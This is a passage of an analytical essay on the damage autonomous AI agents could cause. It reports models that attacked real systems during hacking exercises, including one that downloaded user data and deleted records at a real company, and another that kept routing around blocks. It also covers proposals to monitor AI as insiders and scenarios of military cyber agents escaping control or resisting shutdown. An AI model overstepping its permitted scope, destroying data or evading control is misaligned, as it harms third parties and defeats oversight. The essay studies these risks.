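None of these agents seems to have wanted to hurt anybody. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems and found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to escape oversight. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model knew the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

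On this view the human comparison is misleading, because criminals and spies pursue harmful ends for months, while these agents would have stopped once they finished the exercise. If that is right, the estimate for an agent outside the organisations it attacks should be much lower. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. At the crew rate of $1.6 million in damage per 2,000 hours, 34 hours of attacks would do about $27,000 in damage.

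The estimate for an agent with an employee's access falls much less, because most of it is the cost of responding to the incident, and a company has to investigate deleted records whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The company might lose nothing to theft, since an agent trying to finish an assignment has no use for the money unless it needs to buy something.

The objection also depends on the task having an end. A hacking exercise ends when the agent finds the hidden data, but an instruction to keep raising a trading desk's profits has no end point. Nick Leeson destroyed his bank while trying to recover losses. An agent that kept doubling its bets to meet a target could do as much damage without any hostility.

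Mythos 5 kept looking for another route each time something blocked it, so for estimating damage it resembles a malicious insider more than a careless one. But it had no reason to seek out the most harmful target, and its victims were whoever stood between it and the solution. This makes an extreme loss less likely, but still possible.

### Insider or tool?

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants the US government to treat AI systems as possible insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that official US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and harmful action but not malice, since an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". AI systems now meet the access condition. The Pentagon has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users.

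Pistillo and colleagues see a gap in the government's insider programmes, most of which cover only people. Agencies vet staff before giving them access to secrets and monitor them afterwards. For an AI system, Pistillo and colleagues propose hostile testing in the role it will fill, continuous monitoring that can block its actions, and controls that limit the harm if the monitoring fails. The agency would also decide in advance what behaviour would lead it to revoke a system's access.

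Some IT practitioners think that comparing AI agents to human insiders misunderstands what AI is. They see a model as the next step in automation after scripts and macros, with no more intentions than a script has. In their view, an administrator controls the model, and it will never plug in a USB stick found in the car park out of curiosity, as an employee might. They also argue that a company can enforce rules on software in a way it can't on people.

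Much of this dispute is about words, because the official definitions of an insider don't require intent. The practical disagreement is over whether a company can enforce its rules. It can do so with software that blocks everything outside a short list of permitted actions, but not with only a sentence in the model's instructions, as the three attacks after "DO NOT ATTACK" showed. An agent that can write and run its own programs is hard to confine to a short list, so calling it a tool doesn't settle how far to trust it.

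Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity between human and AI insider risk when they call the two "functionally indistinguishable". A government can threaten a human spy with prison but not an AI system, and an AI system can't physically carry documents out of a building. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't prove that a model will misbehave in real use. Their case for monitoring still holds, because it rests mainly on how much access these systems already have.

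### Cyber agents built for war

An agent that accidentally causes harm during an exercise is very different from one that a state has designed to destroy things. Dubber and Lazar argue that states will build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic. Nobody has publicly shown that such a weapon exists. But when Dubber and Lazar wrote, AI tools could already help with each stage of an attack, and the main thing missing was a planner that could reliably combine them.

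States have a reason to aim these agents at power, fuel and water supplies, since threatening to cut off an enemy's supplies gives a government leverage. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an attack destroys the government or cuts it off from its networks. Such a system would have to keep working when nobody could reach it, so its builders would try to stop it depending on hardware that somebody can switch off. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using these agents before testing them properly.

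A military agent that escaped control would have the advantages of a state team without its restraints. It might start with exploits, hacked servers and a list of targets that its makers had spent years preparing. It would not need a ransom and would have no country to protect from retaliation. A $10 billion loss is a more appropriate comparison for this agent than for any other considered here.

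Dubber and Lazar anticipate the objection that agents are too fragile to survive without human help. They answer that computer networks follow precise rules, which makes them easier for software to handle than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. This answer is only partly convincing, because both worms relied on a rare exploit that happened to work on computers everywhere, whereas an attacker has to learn each power substation separately, as Sandworm did.

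Agents might change that, because studying many different substations mostly takes labour, and a thousand copies of an agent could study a thousand substations at once. That would still be far from a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar borrow a definition of catastrophe that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the lower end of the scale. No cyberattack has come close to that, and Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how likely it is that one would.

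They doubt that a treaty would help, because software is easy to hide and copy, and think a ban might make defenders complacent. Instead, they mostly repeat long-standing advice that operators have put off following because of the cost, such as dividing up networks, keeping paper records and making sure people can run equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.
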